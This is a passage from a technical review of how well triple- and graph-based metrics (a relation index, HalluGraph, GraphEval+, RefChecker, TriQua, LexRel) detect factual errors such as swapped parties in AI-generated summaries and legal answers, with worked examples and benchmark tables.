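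The passive paraphrase causes a different problem. The rules list the grammatical subject of the passive verb, "seller", as a subject. They then add "buyer" from the phrase "by the buyer" but never remove "seller". The program therefore produces both (buyer, owe, dollar) and (seller, owe, dollar), so a true sentence yields the correct triple and the false one from the swapped sentence.

The program extracts no triple from an ordinary passive sentence. In "The seller was sued by the buyer", it treats both parties as subjects and finds no object for the verb. It also extracts nothing from "The buyer was sued by the seller", so it can't tell the two sentences apart.

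Another rule replaces a generic subject with the first person, organization, place or nationality named in the sentence. Suppose a report reads "Harlan sued Orbis after the company missed a payment", and "company" is on the list of generic subjects. A reader will assume that Orbis missed the payment, since Harlan sued over it, but the program picks the first name and records (harlan, miss, payment). The false summary "Harlan missed a payment" is then a perfect match, while the correct "Orbis missed a payment" has no match. The rule never applies to pronouns, because an earlier step drops every subject that isn't a noun.

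To compute the index, let *I*, *R* and *G* be the sets of triples from the input article, the reference summary and the generated summary. Two terms raise the score:

$$EF = \frac{3|I \cap R \cap G|}{|I|+|R|+|G|}, \qquad PH = \frac{2|R \cap G|}{|R|+|G|}.$$

*EF* rewards relations found in all three texts, and *PH* rewards those that the generated summary shares with the reference. Four terms lower the score:

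$$OF = \frac{2(|I \cap G| - |I \cap R \cap G|)}{|I|+|G|}, \qquad NH = \frac{\big||G| - (|R \cap G| + |I \cap G| - |I \cap R \cap G|)\big|}{|G|},$$

$$LF = \frac{|R| - (|I \cap R| - |I \cap R \cap G|)}{|R|+|G|}, \qquad LH = \frac{|I| - |I \cap G|}{|I|+|G|}.$$

*NH* is the share of generated relations that neither the article nor the reference contains. *OF* penalizes relations that are in the article but not in the reference, and *LH* penalizes leaving out relations from the article. *LF* is meant to cover omissions from the reference. The index is

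$$RHI = 1 + \frac{EF + PH}{2} - \frac{OF + NH + LH + LF}{4}.$$

With the source debt sentence as both article and reference, an exact copy scores 1.875. The paraphrase scores 1.5 because of its extra false triple, and the swap scores 0.625, so the index ranks the three correctly. A summary that produces no triples scores 0.75 if *NH* is set to 0 to avoid division by zero.

Katwe and colleagues ran the index on 800 news articles, 200 from XSUM, 200 from XL-Sum and 400 from SummEval. The table gives the results for the XSUM and XL-Sum articles.

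| Summarizer | RHI | Unsupported relations (*NH*) | Omitted source relations (*LH*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.721 | 0.087 | 0.691 |
| T5 | 0.701 | 0.171 | 0.727 |
| PEGASUS | 0.696 | 0.336 | 0.828 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.683 | 0.485 | 0.617 |

The share of unsupported relations varies more than fivefold, but the index varies by only 0.04. Much of the reason is that the index also penalizes omissions. The *LH* term makes up 42% to 54% of each model's total penalty, although a short summary has to leave out most of an article. The *OF* term counts a true relation against a summary if the reference writer left it out. For a contract summary, *NH* alone would be more informative. It would need to be computed without the reference, because otherwise a relation that appears only in the reference counts as supported.

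On the SummEval articles, DistilBART failed to produce usable summaries and had a ROUGE score of zero, yet its index was 0.719, compared with 0.747 to 0.768 for the working models. Rescaling the index between its lowest and highest values widens the gap, but the result then depends on which summaries are compared. The rescaled figures are also inconsistent, since one table ranks BART first on XSUM and XL-Sum, as above, and another ranks T5 first.

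Human-written reference summaries scored 0.92 and 0.96, but these scores are nearly automatic because *PH* is always 1 and *NH* always 0 when the reference is used as the generated summary, regardless of its content.

Katwe and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. Their evidence is t-tests showing that the index differed significantly between summarizers. The index therefore responds to something that differs between models, but average summary length probably would too. The traced examples suggest that the extraction rules need work before anyone uses the index to check who owes whom.

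### HalluGraph, a check for legal answers

*HalluGraph* (Noël, Sedou and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph comparison for legal research tools that answer questions from retrieved documents. The method builds three graphs: *G*_c from the documents, *G*_q from the user's question and *G*_a from the answer. A standard program finds the names, dates and legal provisions that form the nodes *V*, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, extracts the relations that form the edges *E*.

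Entity grounding (EG) is the share of the answer's entities that appear in the documents or the question. Relation preservation (RP) is the share of its relations that do:

$$EG = \frac{|\{v \in V_a : v \text{ matches a node in } V_c \cup V_q\}|}{|V_a|}, \qquad RP = \frac{|\{e \in E_a : e \text{ matches an edge in } E_c \cup E_q\}|}{|E_a|}.$$

Two edges match if they have the same endpoints and compatible labels. The final score is a weighted average, α·EG + (1 − α)·RP, with α usually about 0.7.

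In the swapped debt sentence, both parties appear in the source, so EG is 1. The reversed relation doesn't, so RP is 0 and the score is 0.7. If an answer has five relations and one is reversed, the score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.94. A fully correct answer with eight entities scores at most 0.91 if the extractor misses one of them in the source. The reversed debt is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary extraction errors. If the small model finds no relation in the answer, the program drops RP, and a swapped sentence can score 1.

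Including the question in the comparison is risky. Suppose a user asks "Why does the seller owe the buyer 40,000 dollars?" when the contract states the opposite. The question's graph contains (seller, owe, buyer), so an answer that repeats the mistake has a match for every entity and relation. Noël and colleagues prove that an answer scores 1 on both measures if its graph fits inside the combined graph, and they conclude that such an answer is grounded in the source. The answer in this example meets their condition but is false. Such errors are realistic, since false premises often misled the legal systems that Das and colleagues tested.

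The main test used 550 questions about 25 commercial leases and 550 about 25 appeal court opinions. For each correct answer, Noël and colleagues made a false version by substituting an entity or adding a contradiction, such as an inconsistent calculation. The table gives AUROCs.

| Method | Leases | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| HalluGraph | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Entailment model | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | 0.60 | 0.54 |

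BERTScore was close to chance on both court opinions and leases. HalluGraph did much better than the entailment model on court opinions but only slightly better on leases. However, most of its success came from looking up names (entity grounding), which alone had an average AUROC of 0.87. Relation preservation alone had 0.65, and the two combined had 0.89.

The way the researchers made the errors probably explains this. In their example, "Parkview Realty Inc." replaces "Westfield Properties LLC". If the new name is nowhere in the lease, a program can find the error without checking relations. Noël and colleagues write that relation preservation also guards against swapping landlord and tenant in a payment obligation, but they report no separate result for swaps. Exchanging two parties leaves EG at 1, so detection would depend only on the weaker part of the metric. The same is true of PARCEL's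 authority swaps, because the majority and dissent are both in the opinion.

HalluGraph also needs enough text to build a graph. On TruthfulQA, a set of general questions with contexts of about 85 words, its AUROC was 0.42, and more than 70% of the items produced empty or nearly empty graphs. The leases averaged 520 words and the opinions 650, much shorter than many real ones. On leases with convoluted clauses, the AUROC fell from about 0.94 to 0.85 because the extractor missed entities in stacked conditions, which lowered the scores of correct answers.

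### Checking triples against the text

A program can extract triples from only the generated text and have a model check each one against the source. This removes extraction errors on the source side and solves the problem of converse relations. Given the source sentence "The buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars", a capable model should accept (seller, is creditor of, buyer) and reject (seller, owes, buyer) without a list of converses.

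*GraphEval* (2024) works this way, with an entailment model as the checker. Agrawal (2025), in *Graphing the Truth*, tried to improve on it by extracting triples from the source as well. The new version, GraphEval+, finds the source triples most similar to each generated one and gives only those to the entailment model. Agrawal tested it on the 1,600 SummEval summaries, which people had rated for consistency. (Katwe and colleagues took half of their articles from the same collection but didn't use the ratings.)

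GraphEval+ had a balanced accuracy of 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The published figure for the original GraphEval is 71.5%, and a method that splits the summary into sentences instead of triples reached 70%. GraphEval+ took about eight hours and the sentence method about 30 minutes. Agrawal thinks a rule that treated every failed extraction as a hallucination probably contributed to the low accuracy. A developer should at least report such failures separately, since a failed extraction is not evidence about whether the summary is true.

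*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses language models both to extract triples and to check them. The checker labels each triple as entailed by the source text, contradicted by it or neither. People annotated 11,000 triples from the answers of seven models, with 95% agreement on those that two people labeled. Averaged over seven checkers, checking triples gave a macro-F1 about 10 points higher than checking whole answers and about 5 points higher than checking sentences. When people reviewed GPT-4's extraction on 30 answers, 98% of the triples it extracted were faithful to the answer, and it had found 92% of those it should have.

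Later results are mixed. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested RefChecker with GPT-4.1 on answers to questions about financial reports. Its F1 was 75.9 on answers from a weak model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only 20.6 on answers from GPT-4.1 mini, because it caught just 12% of the hallucinated answers. GPT-4.1 caught 40% of them when asked directly whether each answer was faithful. The labels came from automatic detectors, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all the methods were scored against the same labels. RefChecker may have done worse on GPT-4.1 mini because a stronger model's mistakes are often in calculations, which triples represent poorly.

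In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) tested RefChecker's method with newer open models. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, the share of supported triples correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model. Most statements in a biography have the same subject, which suits triples well but leaves few chances to swap two parties. On CLEARFACTS, a set of short, complex claims with evidence supplied, RefChecker's F1 was 81.1, while the same model reached 86.2 when it checked each claim whole.

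Some of the loss comes from fitting complicated statements into three slots. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. In the TriQua tests, two language models judged that 91% to 93% of the triples extracted from long answers on varied subjects preserved the meaning of the source text, compared with 99% for the biographies.

TriQua therefore attaches qualifiers to a triple when it needs them. The debt becomes

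$$\big((\text{buyer},\ \text{owes},\ \text{seller}),\ \{(\text{amount},\ \text{40,000 dollars})\}\big),$$

with room for a due date or a condition. This keeps the debtor, creditor and amount of one debt together, which separate triples can't do. The new format raised the F1 on CLEARFACTS to 85.9, close to the result for whole claims.

The TriQua score counts the main triple as one unit and each qualifier as another, and gives credit for every correct unit. Liu and colleagues chose this so that one wrong date doesn't cancel an otherwise correct statement. But this gives too much credit to a reversed debt, because a sentence that swaps debtor and creditor could still score 3/4 if the amount, due date and interest rate are right. A contract checker should fail any statement whose main triple is wrong, whatever its qualifiers.

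### Finding the right parties in a legal dispute

Extraction is harder when the text never states the legal relation outright. A judgment may describe a loan, two missed payments and a guarantee from a relative, and leave the reader to work out who is liable to whom. *LexRel* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 1,140 Chinese civil cases. Six legal experts corrected relations that a language model had drafted. The models under test receive the facts as the court found them, without its legal reasoning. They choose the relations from a list of 265 types, then fill in each one's subject, object and content (the rights and duties involved).

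| Model | Relation type, F1 | Subject, object and content, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.762 | 0.382 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.693 | 0.268 |
| GPT-4o | 0.670 | 0.224 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.590 | 0.258 |

The models were much better at recognizing what a case involved, such as a loan contract, than at filling in its details. When a case had several parties, they often picked an object from an ordinary relation in the story instead of the one that mattered legally.

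The scores in the second column depend on more than whether models find the right parties. They also cover the content, a whole paragraph that models often left incomplete, and a wrong relation type in the first step carries over into the second. Cai and colleagues don't give separate scores for subjects and objects. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

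Extraction errors can make a graph comparison reject a correct summary or accept a wrong one. If the source describes a dispute among a buyer, a seller and a broker, and the extractor puts the broker in the seller's place, the source triples will not match those from a correct summary, and the comparison will reject it. If the same model also wrote the summary and confused the same two parties, the wrong triples will match and the summary will pass.
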